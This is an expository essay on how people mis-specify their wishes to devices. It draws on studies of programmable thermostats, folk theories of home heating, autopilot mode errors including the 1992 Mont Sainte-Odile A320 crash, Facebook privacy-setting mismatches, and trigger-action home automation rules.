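Some of the Wisconsin households that Nevius and Pigg interviewed did not want a schedule because somebody was almost always at home. Such homes are common. In Pritoni and colleagues' survey, 57% of respondents said that somebody was at home nearly all the time, the same share as in EIA's 2009 survey. The figure has probably risen since. EIA's *Household demographics of U.S. homes, by home size, 2024* (2026) reports that someone is typically at home on all five weekdays in 86.9 million of 132.5 million homes, or 66%. Only about one home in ten has nobody at home on any weekday.

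A retired couple might want 69°F whenever they are up and also sleep well at that temperature. If they press hold at 69°F, the setting fully matches their preferences, but a survey would count them among the people who fail to use their programmable thermostat.

Another 24% of homes have someone in on one to four weekdays. Many thermostats apply the same program from Monday to Friday, which doesn't suit a household where someone works from home only on Tuesdays and Thursdays. The household must either heat an empty house on three days or have a cold, occupied one on two. The interface is responsible for some of the loss in both cases, and keeping the temperature constant may well be the better option.

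In EIA's 2005 survey, 60% of owners said they used the thermostat to lower the temperature at night in winter, but only 45% did so during the day. Peffer and colleagues suggest that the difference may be because about half of homes had someone in all day. But daytime occupancy cannot explain why the other 40% of owners did not use the thermostat to lower the temperature at night. Some people who are home all day would be just as comfortable in a cooler bedroom and would like the lower bill.

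The answers behind Pritoni and colleagues' 39% sound less like considered choices. Fourteen per cent of owners did not know where the program settings were, and 25% knew where to find them but not how to change them. Some of these people may still have had the temperatures they wanted, since few people learn to use a function they don't need, and someone content with a constant temperature has no reason to look for the settings. Pritoni and colleagues report the figures for programming and occupancy separately, so it is impossible to tell how many of the 39% lived in a house where a daytime setback would have been useless.

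In an unpaid online survey that Meier and colleagues ran through Facebook, Craigslist and similar channels, 89% of 81 respondents said they rarely or never adjusted the thermostat to set a weekday or weekend program. This figure is hard to interpret because it may include people who once entered a good schedule and have had no reason to change it since.

Some evidence also suggests that most people are reasonably happy with their heating and cooling. Peffer and colleagues cite a 2008 national survey in which 49% of homeowners were very satisfied with their home comfort system, 43% somewhat satisfied, and 8% not at all satisfied. The question covered the whole heating and cooling system, and people can be satisfied without knowing that a better schedule exists. Still, those answers would be hard to reconcile with severe discomfort in half of all homes with programmable thermostats.

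The clearer failures are among people who want a different setting but don't dare to enter it. In six interviews in Berkeley and San Francisco, Meier and colleagues met people who were worried about touching the thermostat. One said, "I don't want to mess it up." If such a person would prefer a cooler bedroom, their settings don't match their preference, even though they have never made an error entering them. The same goes for someone who keeps the temperature constant only because they wrongly believe that setbacks waste energy.

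### Holds that outlast their purpose

The retired couple's hold is deliberate. Someone else might press hold on a snowy Sunday to keep the house at 72°F, forget, and heat an empty house every working day until March. A single thermostat reading would be the same in both homes.

People who say they use a program while their thermostat is in hold are the most likely to have forgotten the hold. Pritoni and colleagues' photographs revealed about five such people, and the Wisconsin families probably include several more. If they prefer the schedule they think is running, they have mis-specified their preference. Meier and colleagues offer another explanation for some of them, that people do not understand the word "programmable". Someone who sets 70°F and presses hold might call that programming, and might be getting exactly the temperature they want.

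Participants in the laboratory test confused temporary overrides, timed holds, permanent holds and the "away" and "vacation" modes, and the labels did little to help them. This confusion could lead to unintended holds. Someone who wants one warm evening but chooses a permanent hold will get that evening's temperature for weeks.

Other people can't find the hold function when they need it, for instance before a two-week holiday. In the home test, only one of the six participants used it properly. The others switched the thermostat off, changed the settings for every day of the schedule, or did not complete the task.

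Some of the workarounds still achieve the assigned goal of a lower temperature. Switching the heating off for two weeks is mostly harmless around San Francisco, though it could freeze the pipes in a Wisconsin January. Rewriting the whole schedule also works if the family remembers to restore the old one when it gets back. One in six people found the intended function, but a larger share may have got the result they wanted.

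The laboratory version was more lenient, because Perry and colleagues accepted any method of keeping the temperature constant during a five-day trip. On the web page, 75% of participants succeeded, compared with fewer than half on the model with physical buttons. Only one person succeeded on the model with the hidden heat switch, and it took them five minutes. Many participants changed the temperature separately for every period of every day, and a common error was to exit without saving, which lost all the changes. At home, a family that made this mistake would probably leave on holiday believing it had turned the heating down.

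### Wrong clocks and misread displays

A wrong clock is the least ambiguous fault. If the clock is an hour slow, a schedule set to warm the house at six starts at seven, which hardly anybody wants. About 15% of Pritoni and colleagues' respondents said their thermostat had the wrong time, and half of those clocks were off by an hour or more. In an earlier survey of 63 people, Berkeley Lab found wrong clocks in 20% of homes. Pritoni and colleagues suspect the true share is higher, particularly in places that change their clocks twice a year.

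A clock error of ten minutes hardly matters, and when a thermostat is on hold, its clock has no effect on the heating. If the thermostats with badly wrong clocks were on hold as often as the photographed ones, roughly 5% of the respondents' thermostats would have been running a program an hour or more off. That is much less than 39% or 53%, but nearly all of it would be real mis-specification.

Correcting the clock can be harder than it should be. In the laboratory, everyone could set the time on one touchscreen model, but only 73% could set the time and day on another. A third model required going through three menus and then pressing buttons eight more times. In the home test, one participant was confident that she had set the clock, but she had changed Monday's wake-up time instead, which would have left both settings wrong.

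People also misread the display. Pritoni and colleagues compared respondents' answers with photographs and found that more than 20% had confused the setpoint with the current room temperature. Carelessness doesn't explain all of these errors, since some models show only one of the two numbers and others stop showing the room temperature while in hold. In the laboratory, people read the setpoint well on three models and badly on the other two. They usually read out the room temperature by mistake, especially on models that show only one number.

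Someone who comes in from the cold and mistakes a room temperature of 64°F for the setpoint may turn up a thermostat that was already heating towards 70°F. Misreading the schedule has a slower effect, because it prevents people from finding mistakes they have already made. When Perry and colleagues asked participants for the temperature set for Thursday at nine in the evening, the best result was 71%, again on the web page. On the model with physical buttons, participants had to step through each period of the week in order and could not go back if they passed the right one.

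### Schedules from the factory or a previous owner

Many people live with a thermostat that somebody else picked. In Pritoni and colleagues' survey, about 40% of programmable thermostat owners said no one in the family had chosen the device, and the figure for thermostats of all kinds was 65%. In Meier and colleagues' online survey, the respondent or someone else in the household had chosen only 19% of the thermostats. The rest came from landlords, builders, contractors and previous owners, who may have cared more about price than ease of use. Seventy per cent of Pritoni and colleagues' respondents did not know where the manual was.

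None of these studies recorded who had entered a thermostat's schedule, so it is unclear whether people who inherited a thermostat also inherited its schedule. But the 14% of owners who did not know where the program settings were are unlikely to have entered a schedule recently. If their thermostats were in program mode, the times probably came from the factory, an installer, a previous occupant or another member of the household.

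Whether keeping the factory schedule counts as a failure depends on how well it fits the household. A couple who both leave for work at half past seven may be comfortable with it. For a night-shift nurse, the same schedule would turn the heating down just as she got home in the morning. One participant in Meier and colleagues' home test, who worked from home, was puzzled by the names of the four periods (wake, leave, return and sleep), two of which did not describe anything they regularly did.

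People who dislike an inherited schedule and cannot work out how to change it can still press the hold button. The nurse might press it at 68°F and leave it there for years, paying to heat the house while she is at work. This would suit her better than the factory schedule, though not as well as a schedule of her own. In Carrier's data, her thermostat would have counted as following a program before she pressed the button and as one of the 53% afterwards.

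## How wrong beliefs and hidden modes produce wrong instructions

Someone who knows what they want and presses the button they intended can still give the wrong instruction if they are mistaken about what the machine will do. They may misunderstand how the machine works. Or they may understand it well but be wrong about which mode it is in, so an entry that would be right in one mode does something else in another.

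As in the earlier discussion of shortfalls, f(s) is what the system does with specification s. Let g(s) be what the user believes it will do. Users choose the specification whose expected result, g(s), they like best, but they get f(s). If g is wrong, they are worse off only when the error changes their choice. For example, a person who turns the heating down at night for a bad reason gets the same indoor temperature and the same bill as a neighbour who does it for a good one.

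### The feedback theory and the valve theory

In *Two Theories of Home Heat Control* (1986), the anthropologist Willett Kempton studied what ordinary people think a thermostat does. He drew on interviews about energy with 30 Michigan households and on eight more focused interviews with 12 people about comfort and thermostats. He found two folk theories, which are shared explanations that people pick up from experience and from each other.

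In the feedback theory, the thermostat senses the room temperature and switches the furnace on and off to keep it near the setting. The furnace runs at one constant rate, so the thermostat can only control how long it runs. Heating engineers consider this theory simplified but essentially correct. In the valve theory, a higher thermostat setting makes the furnace produce heat faster, as turning up the knob on a gas burner does. One of Kempton's informants, a well-educated man he calls Bill, compared the thermostat to the accelerator of a car. Bill thought the house kept a steady temperature because its occupants found a setting at which the heat coming in equaled the heat leaking out.

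Suppose two people each come home to a house at 58°F and want it at 68°F, and each furnace can warm the rooms by 5°F an hour. The person with the feedback theory sets the thermostat to 68°F and waits two hours. The person with the valve theory sets it to 80°F to warm the house faster, as Bill said he might. Both furnaces run at the same rate, so the second house also takes two hours to reach 68°F. If its owner then turns the thermostat down to 68°F, heating costs the same in both houses. If the owner forgets, the furnace keeps running until somebody notices the heat or the house reaches 80°F, nearly two and a half hours later.

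Bill did not always follow his own theory. He thought it "sinful" to turn the heat up so high, and felt he ought to choose the temperature he would eventually want and put up with the cold until then. This led him to choose the same setting as someone who believed the feedback theory, so an observer who saw only the setting could not have told which theory he held.

Kempton's evidence from recorded settings, which came from 26 townhouses in New Jersey, has the same difficulty. In one townhouse, somebody adjusted the thermostat at least hourly whenever anyone was awake, and the settings ranged from 61°F to 85°F over two years. You would expect this from people trying to balance heat against leakage by hand. But Kempton had no interviews with these families, and he acknowledges that two people who disagreed about the temperature could have produced the same record.

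Kempton's estimate that 25% to 50% of Americans used at least part of the valve theory rests on small samples. Two of his 12 informants gave it in full and at least three more in part. In a Welsh study of 38 new rural houses, 62% of residents said that a cold house would warm up faster with the thermostat turned up full. Other researchers asked 43 students in Cambridge, Massachusetts, how they would heat a cold house quickly. Between 24% and 46% chose a setting above the temperature they wanted, depending on which similar devices they had been asked about first. A belief that shifts this much with the preceding questions is probably loosely held, and Kempton suspected that most people combined the two theories.

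### Useful mistakes and costly ones

More surprisingly, Kempton claims that the valve theory often works. The theory implies that people should turn the heating up when the weather gets colder. A perfect thermostat would make this unnecessary, but in many houses the draughty rooms far from the furnace get colder in cold weather, and a higher setting helps. Turning the thermostat up on entering a cold house can also make sense. Walls and furniture warm more slowly than air, so a person loses heat to them and still feels cold when the air has reached the right temperature. Making the air warmer for a while compensates for this.

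That argument favours the valve theory less than Kempton suggests. Someone who knows that the thermostat is a switch can also feel cold at 68°F and raise the setting to 71°F for an hour. They need only respond to how they feel, without any theory about furnaces. Kempton also did not calculate how much warmer the air would have to be, or for how long, and the valve theory does not specify either.

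Anyone who thinks of the thermostat as a valve correctly expects a lower setting to use less gas, although the real reason is that a cooler house loses less heat to the outdoors. The feedback theory alone doesn't imply this. One woman told Kempton that her husband refused to believe in night setbacks. He argued that once everything in the house had cooled to 55°F, reheating it to 65°F would take more fuel than leaving the thermostat at 65°F all night.

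The husband had correctly noticed that the furnace must work hard in the morning. But the heat it puts back into the walls and furniture replaces heat they gave up while the house cooled and the furnace burned no fuel. Less heat also escaped during that time because the house was cooler. The setback therefore saves fuel in an ordinary house with a furnace. The husband's theory of the thermostat was the more accurate one, but it led him to a conclusion that would use more fuel. Kempton feared that converting everyone to the feedback theory could waste far more fuel through abandoned setbacks than it saved by preventing forgotten high settings.

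Pritoni and colleagues tested these beliefs with true-or-false questions in their online survey. All three statements are false for a conventional American heating system:

| Statement | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| A higher setting heats the house faster | 39% |
| The thermostat directly controls the temperature of the air coming out of the system | 62% |
| Lowering the temperature at night or when the house is empty uses more energy than keeping it constant | 36% |

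The paper's text gives 36% for the first statement and its table gives 39%, but the margin of error is plus or minus 7 percentage points. The format is a larger source of uncertainty, because respondents with no opinion had to pick an answer, and random answers would produce 50%.

Pritoni and colleagues take the 62% as further evidence that people think of the thermostat as a valve, but many people seem to have separate ideas about heating that they have never had to reconcile. At least 23% of respondents must have agreed that the thermostat sets the temperature of the supplied air without agreeing that a higher setting heats the house faster, although hotter air would heat it faster. This inconsistency fits Kempton's suspicion that most people mix the theories.

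The belief about setbacks is likely to do the most harm because its effects are hard to notice. Someone who turns the thermostat up to 80°F to get warm soon notices the mistake because the room becomes too hot. But someone who keeps it at a constant 68°F to lower their bill pays slightly more every month, with no cheaper bill for comparison. If they would have been just as happy in a cooler bedroom, they have mis-specified their preference. The survey did not link beliefs to settings, so it is unclear how many of the 36% acted on this belief. Some may have wanted a warm house at night anyway.

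These beliefs are true in some homes. If a large jump in the setting triggers a heat pump's backup heater, the house may warm up faster at a much higher price, and a deep setback can lose some or all of its savings. How a thermostat's setting affects heating depends on the equipment it controls, which most people have never looked at.

Explaining how a machine works may not help for long. Bill recalled being told once or twice how a thermostat worked, but he had forgotten. During the interview he worked out part of the feedback theory to explain why his parents' furnace went on and off in the night. Seven months later he told Kempton that he had forgotten that too and had probably gone back to his old habits. Three other people told Kempton they had repeatedly tried and failed to convince their spouses that turning the thermostat up does not heat the house faster. However, Kempton found that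 people chose the feedback theory without any teaching when they could see the system operating, which suggests that a light showing when the furnace is running might help more than a leaflet.

### Right entry, wrong mode

A thermostat treats a setting of 72°F as the lowest temperature to allow when it is set to heat, and as the highest when it is set to cool. Someone who feels chilly on a spring morning and enters 72°F while the switch is still on "cool" will get no heat, even if they understand how thermostats work.

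This is a mode error, which means carrying out an intention in a way that suits one mode when the device is in another. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter in a book on accidents in complex systems called *Behind Human Error*, stresses that such an error requires both a user who loses track of the mode and a system that interprets the same input differently in different modes.

Norman's gulfs of execution and evaluation help to show where a wrong instruction begins. Someone who sets a thermostat to 80°F to heat a house faster errs in the gulf of execution, by choosing a command that does not do what they think. A mode error also results in a wrong command, but it begins in the gulf of evaluation, when the user fails to see what state the machine is in.

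Airline pilots have been the main subjects of research on mode errors, because modern airliners have so many modes. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, studied the Boeing 737-300, whose flight management system offers at least five ways to change altitude. They had 20 airline pilots, one at a time, fly a simulator for an hour. Fourteen had flown aircraft with such automation for an average of about 1,000 hours. The other six had no such experience and were finishing their training on the 737-300. The scenario included routine tasks and situations that the researchers had designed to expose gaps in the pilots' knowledge.

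Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had any trouble with the routine tasks, but more had trouble with the unusual situations. Just before take-off, the researchers asked each pilot how they would abandon the take-off at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the automatic throttle pushes the engines back up to take-off power even after the pilot has pulled the levers back, so the pilot has to disconnect it. Sixteen of the 20 left this step out of their answer. Seven knew no way to leave the automatic approach mode once it had locked on to the runway's radio beams, and only three knew all three ways.

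One error in the study closely resembles what happens with household devices. Pilots entered new target values, such as an altitude, and then forgot to engage the mode that would act on them. Five of the six new pilots did this at least once, compared with two of the 14 experienced ones. The group was small, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. In seven of the 11 cases, the pilot had made every necessary entry but activated nothing. Most of the forgotten modes required the pilot to type values on one panel and press a button on another, and Sarter and Woods suggest that this separation may have contributed.

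The pilots were also slow to notice when indications disappeared. During the final descent, the researchers cut off the radio signal that guides the aircraft down to the runway, which made two indications vanish from the main display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the screen.

These numbers show how pilots handled a deliberately difficult test and are little guide to how often mode errors happen on real flights. Many of the results also come from spoken answers. A pilot who could not recite the rule about the throttles might still have felt the levers move and held them back, as two of the 20 said they would. Sarter and Woods doubted that this would work, because a pilot who did not expect the levers to move would not be ready for it.

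### The descent towards Strasbourg

The best-known case that people attribute to a mode error is the crash of an Airbus A320 operated by the French airline Air Inter on the night of 20 January 1992. It killed 87 of the 96 people on board. The main source is the Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993), which is more cautious than many retellings.

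The A320's autopilot had two modes for controlling a descent. In vertical-speed mode the pilot chose a rate in feet per minute, and in flight-path-angle mode an angle in degrees. Both modes used the same knob and the same small window. The window showed a descent of 3.3 degrees as "-3.3" and one of 3,300 feet per minute as "-33", since it left off the last two zeros. Letters about a third the height of the digits showed which mode was active. A separate button switched modes and also changed the sideways guidance, pairing vertical speed with a compass heading and path angle with a track over the ground.

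The crew changed their planned approach late. While briefing the new one, the captain correctly worked out that the slope on the chart meant an angle of 3.3 degrees. A controller then gave headings, which the captain followed in heading mode, and this also put the autopilot in vertical-speed mode. Air Inter's procedure called for switching to the other pair of modes before the turn towards the runway. The investigators found that the autopilot was almost certainly still in vertical-speed mode when the descent began. The aircraft descended at 3,300 feet per minute instead of about 800 and hit a mountain roughly a minute later.

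Why it descended so fast remains uncertain. The Commission of Investigation's *Direct Causes of the Accident* (1993), the chapter with the official finding, states that investigators could not establish the reason "with any degree of certainty". They kept three explanations:

| Explanation | What the crew would have believed | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| They forgot to change mode, or pressed the wrong button | That they had entered an angle of 3.3 degrees | Quite probable |
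| They chose to stay in vertical-speed mode and dialled the briefed number out of habit | That they had entered a suitable vertical speed | Quite probable |
| The button failed, or the equipment corrupted the value | That they had entered a correct value, as they had | Very improbable |

Only the explanation in the top row is a mode error in the strict sense. In the middle row's explanation, the crew knew the mode but entered the wrong number. The FAA's *Airbus A320-111*, a later account of the crash, reports that the investigation called the mix-up of modes "highly probable". The Commission itself used weaker wording and gave the alternative the same rating. The Strasbourg crash is therefore good evidence that the design allowed a disastrous confusion between modes, but weaker evidence that this crew confused them.

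The investigators could not demonstrate that the layout had caused the accident, but they concluded that a pilot could easily confuse 33 with 3.3, especially one new to the aircraft, and that looking at the window afterwards would hardly ever reveal the mistake. The button for switching modes was identical to a nearby one that displayed altitude in metres. Instructors had also seen many errors of this type during A320 training.

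Whatever the cause, neither pilot noticed in time how fast the aircraft was descending. The vertical-speed reading turned amber about 40 seconds before the impact. Twelve seconds later the captain extended the airbrakes because the aircraft was gaining speed, apparently without asking why. Both pilots were busy lining up with the runway and had left the descent to the autopilot. The captain had only about 160 hours of experience on the A320, and the co-pilot about 60. Air Inter had not fitted its A320s with the alarm that warns pilots when they are getting too close to the ground.

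By the following month the French aviation authority had warned airlines about confusing the two modes, according to the Commission of Investigation's *Recommendations Concerning the Crew* (1993). The Commission (1993) also recommended showing the chosen descent value on the pilots' main display and changing the small window to show the value unambiguously in ordinary units. The window now shows all four digits of a vertical speed, so "-3300" no longer resembles "-3.3". Pilots can still forget to change mode, but they are much more likely to notice.

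### Hold as a hidden mode

*Thermostat Interface and Usability* (Meier, Aragon and colleagues, 2010) lists a hold or override option among the features that a programmable thermostat needed for the ENERGY STAR label. In either mode, a person presses an arrow until the display shows 72°F, but an override expires at the next scheduled change, perhaps at ten that evening, while a hold continues past it.

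The number means the same thing in both modes, unlike the digits in the A320's window, and only how long the setting lasts differs. This makes the mistake much less dangerous but also harder to notice. The house is at 72°F that evening in either mode, so the user can't detect the mistake by checking the temperature then. The difference appears only after ten o'clock, when everyone may be asleep.

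A forgotten hold can also override a schedule entered later. If a family programs a new schedule while the thermostat is still in hold, the device stores the schedule but doesn't run it. The new pilots who entered an altitude without engaging anything made essentially the same mistake.

Thermostats usually display the word "hold", just as the A320 displayed its mode, so such modes are hidden only in the sense that people overlook them. On one model that Pritoni and colleagues saw in their photographs, the word replaced the clock, so someone who had forgotten what "hold" meant might have concluded that the thermostat had no clock.

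Some mode failures begin without a wrong entry. Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997) defines widely used terms for how people rely on automatic systems. "Use" is a person's choice to switch automation on or off. "Misuse" is relying on it too much, for instance by not monitoring it, and "disuse" is neglecting automation that would help. "Abuse" is when designers and managers automate a task without proper regard for the people who must work with the result.

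Failing to monitor the descent near Strasbourg was misuse in this sense. The husband who rejected night setbacks would be an example of disuse if he had a thermostat that could run them. But the four terms describe how much people rely on a machine, and a person can rely on it the right amount and still type 33 in the wrong mode. Blaming such accidents on overconfidence in automation explains why nobody caught the error, but not how it happened.

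### From pilots to householders

The fact that trained pilots lose track of modes does not show that ordinary people at home do so far more often, because a thermostat has only a handful of modes compared with an airliner's dozens. The pilots' worst results came from rare emergencies with no domestic equivalent, so a figure like 16 out of 20 has no bearing on thermostats. Time pressure, which mattered greatly near Strasbourg, is also mostly absent at home, where a family has months to notice a forgotten hold.

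Householders also get less help and practice than pilots. Airlines train and test their pilots, give them written procedures, and seat a second pilot beside them to check what they enter. The Commission cites research suggesting that it takes about 500 hours of practice to make operating a complex system automatic. Someone who spends a minute a day at the thermostat gets about six hours of practice a year and would need about 80 years to reach 500. A thermostat is much simpler, so this comparison overstates the practice needed, but someone who uses hold twice a year may never get past the stage at which the new pilots kept forgetting to engage a mode.

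The mechanism behind mode errors in cockpits applies to thermostats better than the numbers do. Errors become likely when one control serves several modes, when the indicator of the current mode is small, and when entering a value is separate from activating it. All three conditions occur on thermostats, and there is direct evidence from homes and laboratories that people confuse holds with overrides and believe a program is running when it is not. The cockpit research helps explain these findings, but they do not depend on it.

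The two groups seem to differ in confidence. Sarter and Woods found signs that pilots overestimated how well they understood the automation, and one pilot told them afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." Bill described himself as ignorant about thermostats even though he had a complete theory and a set of working rules. Kempton noticed the same insecurity in others who held the valve theory, and even in people at his talks who hesitated to ask questions in case their own theory was wrong. An overconfident pilot may enter a rash instruction, while a householder who expects to be wrong may leave a bad setting alone for years.

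## Comparing what people meant with what they set

Most thermostat studies recorded how people used the device but not what they wanted from it. Researchers studying Facebook's privacy settings have recorded both, by asking people who should see a post or photo and then checking who can. The outcome is also easier to judge than a heating schedule, because a stranger either can or cannot see a photo.

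### Sharing intentions and Facebook posts

For *A Study of Privacy Settings Errors in an Online Social Network*, Madejski, Johnson and Bellovin recruited 65 students at Columbia University in late 2010 and paid them $10 each. The students filled in a table with a row for each of 12 kinds of information, such as family, religion and alcohol, and a column for each of four audiences: friends, friends of friends, members of the university network, and strangers. In each of the 48 cells, they chose to show the information, hide it, or say that they did not care.

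A Facebook application then sorted each student's posts by keyword and checked who could see them, using a dummy account the researchers had created for each audience. When a post's visibility conflicted with the table, the application showed it to the student, who judged whether it was a mistake. This step was essential because keyword matching is crude (a post about a bar exam might end up under alcohol). The application flagged 70,402 possible mistakes, over a thousand per student.

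All 65 students confirmed at least one mistake, and together they confirmed 1,191, or about 18 each. In 65% of these, the settings showed people something the student had meant to hide from them, and in the other 35% they hid something the student had wanted people to see. Yet 95% of the students had said at the start that their settings reflected their attitude to privacy.

Eighteen of the 48 cells (38%) contained at least one real mistake. This is not the share of posts with the wrong audience, because the application asked only whether a cell contained any real mistake. A cell with one wrong post among 200 counted the same as a cell in which every post was wrong.

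The students said they would do nothing about 76% of the mistakes they had just confirmed. They were willing to act on 30% of the mistakes that exposed too much and 15% of those that hid too much. Madejski and colleagues conclude that most users "cannot or will not fix such errors", which leaves open two very different explanations. One is the interface. Facebook organised its settings by type of post, such as photos, links and events, while the students' intentions concerned subjects, so a student who wanted to hide posts about alcohol from strangers had to choose an audience post by post. Comments on a friend's page usually follow the friend's settings, which is another limit of the interface. The other explanation is that many students may have decided that correcting old posts was not worth the effort, especially as 91% said they had never had an accidental leak of information on Facebook.

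Pointing out a mistake may not be enough to get people to correct it, even when they care about it. In *Oops, I Did it Again*, Egelman, Oates and Krishnamurthi (2011) gave Facebook users realistic sharing tasks that the site's controls could not express. Alerting users to possible errors did not help, but they made significantly fewer errors when the researchers also offered them alternatives.

### Wishes about particular photos

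Asking about subjects such as alcohol forces people to generalise. Liu, Gummadi and colleagues (2011), in *Analyzing Facebook Privacy Settings*, asked about individual photos instead. They paid 200 workers on Mechanical Turk $1 each to install an application that showed them up to ten of their own photos. For each photo, the workers chose who should ideally be able to see it: only themselves, some friends, all friends, friends of friends, or everyone.

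Of 907 photos that the application picked at random, 332 (37%) had the setting their owner described. Another 443 were visible to more people than the owner wanted, and 132 to fewer. Of the wrong settings, 77% therefore exposed too much, though the paper's abstract says they "almost always" do.

Facebook's default setting, which let every user see a photo, explains part of the problem. Of the random photos, 414 had this setting, but the owners wanted it for only 118 of them. However, Liu and colleagues also asked about 768 photos with other settings, and only 39% of those settings matched what the owner wanted. Of the rest, 254 photos were visible to too many people and 218 to too few.

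Some photos would match by luck. To estimate how many, one can multiply the share of photos that had each of the five settings by the share whose owner wanted that setting, then add the results. On Liu and colleagues' counts, about 28% of the random photos would match even if the owners' wishes had no connection to their settings, because a few options are so common. In fact, 37% matched. Among the photos with non-default settings, 39% matched, compared with the 33% expected by chance.

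Either people's settings have very little to do with their wishes, or their answers were a poor record of those wishes. Some of the answers are odd. Owners said that nobody else should be able to see 106 of the 907 photos, but only three of those 106 had that setting. This is a surprising wish for one in nine photos on a social network, even though people do store private photos on Facebook and regret old ones. The whole survey took people six and a half minutes on average. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that users may not have thought through what a setting implies, and that their answers may change over time.

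Photos in the same album also had to share a setting, so an owner who wanted different audiences for two of them had to move one out of the album.

### Separating beliefs from wishes

Netter, Riesner and colleagues, in *Privacy Settings in Online Social Networks*, invited 68 people, nearly all with an academic background, to the University of Regensburg in the winter of 2011–12. A screen showed one of the participant's own Facebook items above the names of 15 people: 12 contacts, ranging from close friends to parents and loose acquaintances, and three strangers. Participants selected the people they thought could see the item and, separately, the people they wanted to see it.

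This produced 8,505 item-person pairs. Participants' beliefs matched the actual visibility in 82.1% of pairs, and their wishes matched it in 75.4%. The gap between these rates and Liu and colleagues' 37% does not necessarily mean that the German participants were more careful, because the two studies counted mismatches differently. Liu and colleagues would count a setting as wrong if someone wanted "all friends" but had set "friends of friends". In Regensburg, all 12 contacts could see the item under either setting, so the same mistake would usually have gone unnoticed.

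The errors also differed in direction. Netter and colleagues' percentages imply that in a little over half of the mismatched pairs, the contact could not see something the participant wanted to share with them. The unwanted exposure mostly involved people the participants barely knew. Loose acquaintances could see an item that the participant wanted to withhold from them in 21.6% of cases, compared with 3.2% for close friends.

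Netter and colleagues also asked about 357 items that were at least a year old. Participants wanted to leave 63% as they were, restrict 27%, and delete nearly 10%. They wanted to restrict or delete 83% of the old items that surprised them. Many of these settings could have been right when the person posted the item. Comparing an old setting with a new answer cannot show whether the person chose badly or later changed their mind. In either case, a setting that no longer suits its owner is a mis-specification.

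Facebook has since overhauled its privacy controls several times. *Misalignments and Demographic Differences in Expected and Actual Privacy Settings on Facebook* (Lowens, Scarnecchia and colleagues, 2025) studied 195 American users in early 2023, using a browser extension that read 18 settings from each person's account. Everyone was wrong about at least one setting, and people were wrong about 5.74 of the 18 on average, or 32%. They often thought their settings were more restrictive than they were.

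The 32% figure is a poor estimate of how many settings people would want to change, because it counts mismatches between a setting and a belief, including every answer of "I don't know". Someone who has forgotten that strangers can find them by email address may not mind. Lowens and colleagues asked participants to rate their concern about each actual setting from one to five. The average was 2.37 for settings that participants had been wrong about and 2.34 for those they had been right about. However, participants trusted Facebook less after seeing their settings, so low concern about each one does not prove that they were happy with their settings overall.

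### Rules about events and states

Users only have to pick an audience for a privacy setting, but to write a home-automation rule they have to describe a situation. These rules have the form "if this happens, do that", and researchers call writing them trigger-action programming. IFTTT, short for "if this then that", is a well-known service for it.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Helping Users Debug Trigger-Action Programs*, divide a rule into a trigger, optional conditions and an action. The trigger is an event, a change at an exact moment, such as a door opening. A condition concerns a state, which can last for hours, such as the door being open. When the event occurs, the system acts only if the conditions are true at that moment.

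Suppose someone wants to avoid heating the street at night and asks for this rule: "If the bedroom window is open and it is after ten, turn the heating off." The sentence has at least three readings, which produce different results depending on when somebody opens the window:

| Reading | Window opened at 9:30 | Window opened at 10:30 |
|---|---|---|
| When the window opens, if it is after ten | Heating stays on | Heating goes off at 10:30 |
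| When the clock reaches ten, if the window is open | Heating goes off at 10:00 | Heating stays on |
| Whenever it is after ten and the window is open | Heating goes off at 10:00 | Heating goes off at 10:30 |

The person almost certainly wants the reading in the bottom row. If the system starts rules only from events, they need two rules, one for each of the other readings. A user who writes only the rule that starts when the window opens may test it at eleven, see it work, and then heat an open bedroom all night whenever they go to bed early. If the system accepts both rules, the loss comes from the user leaving one out. But *Language and Temporal Aspects* (2023) points out that IFTTT allows only basic rules triggered by a single event. In such a simple system, much of the loss comes from the interface.

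The action is also ambiguous. If the person closes the window at midnight, they may expect the heating to come back on, but the rule only turns it off. Huang and Cakmak (2015), in *Supporting mental model accuracy in trigger-action programming*, distinguish instantaneous actions, such as sending an email, from extended actions, such as brewing a pot of coffee, and sustained actions, such as keeping a light on. In two user studies, they found that people interpreted rules inconsistently and made errors when creating rules to produce a specified behaviour. The creation errors are more direct evidence of mis-specification because the researchers knew what each rule was supposed to do.

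Reading a rule correctly can also be hard. *How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming* (2019) reports an online study in which 153 people predicted what pre-written rules would do. Half of the rules contained one of ten kinds of bug, involving control flow, timing or users' mistaken expectations. For most kinds of bug, people found faulty rules harder to predict than sound ones. This suggests that users would struggle to spot such mistakes in their own rules, but it does not show how often they would make them.

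### Describing the goal in ordinary words

One way to avoid these errors is to let people describe the result they want. AutoTap lets users state properties that should hold in their home, such as "the bedroom heating is never on while the window is open", and generates the rules itself. Novices made significantly fewer mistakes with it than when they wrote the rules. That makes sense for the bedroom example, where the property is about states and the user never has to decide which event should start the rule.

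Language models could go further by accepting any description. *Bridging the gap between natural user expression with complex automation programming* (2024) explores using them to turn people's natural expressions into automations. But a model that receives the sentence about the bedroom window still has to choose among the three readings, and the wording may not show which one the user meant. Non-programmers often confuse events with states, as Andrao, Treccani and Zancanaro point out in *Making trigger-action rules more comprehensible* (2025).

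The wording of a rule may help people understand it. Zancanaro (2022) reports that using "when" and "while" together in a rule helped people tell events from states, though this evidence comes from a qualitative study. Explaining how the system evaluates rules also made people better at identifying the ones that would not do what they wanted. A language model could restate a rule using "when" and "while" before running it, or ask the user what should happen if the window is already open at ten.

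### Laboratory rules and people's own

In a laboratory, researchers choose the goal, often a difficult one. Zhang and colleagues had 30 people repair faulty rules in a simulated house with 162 devices, over a total of 84 hours. The researchers designed the rules to be nearly right. For example, one set kept a room bright but sometimes opened the shade while people were asleep. Participants without special tools often could not fix the rules, but because the researchers had planted the faults, this result is weak evidence of how common faulty rules are in real homes.

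People at home may stick to simpler rules. Zhang and colleagues say this kind of programming works very well for simple tasks, but they also cite real-world studies in which some people struggled to write correct rules even for common daily tasks. People at home know their own routines and can see what their rules do, but a rule may run only a couple of times a day, so a fault that occurs only on an unusual evening can take weeks to appear.

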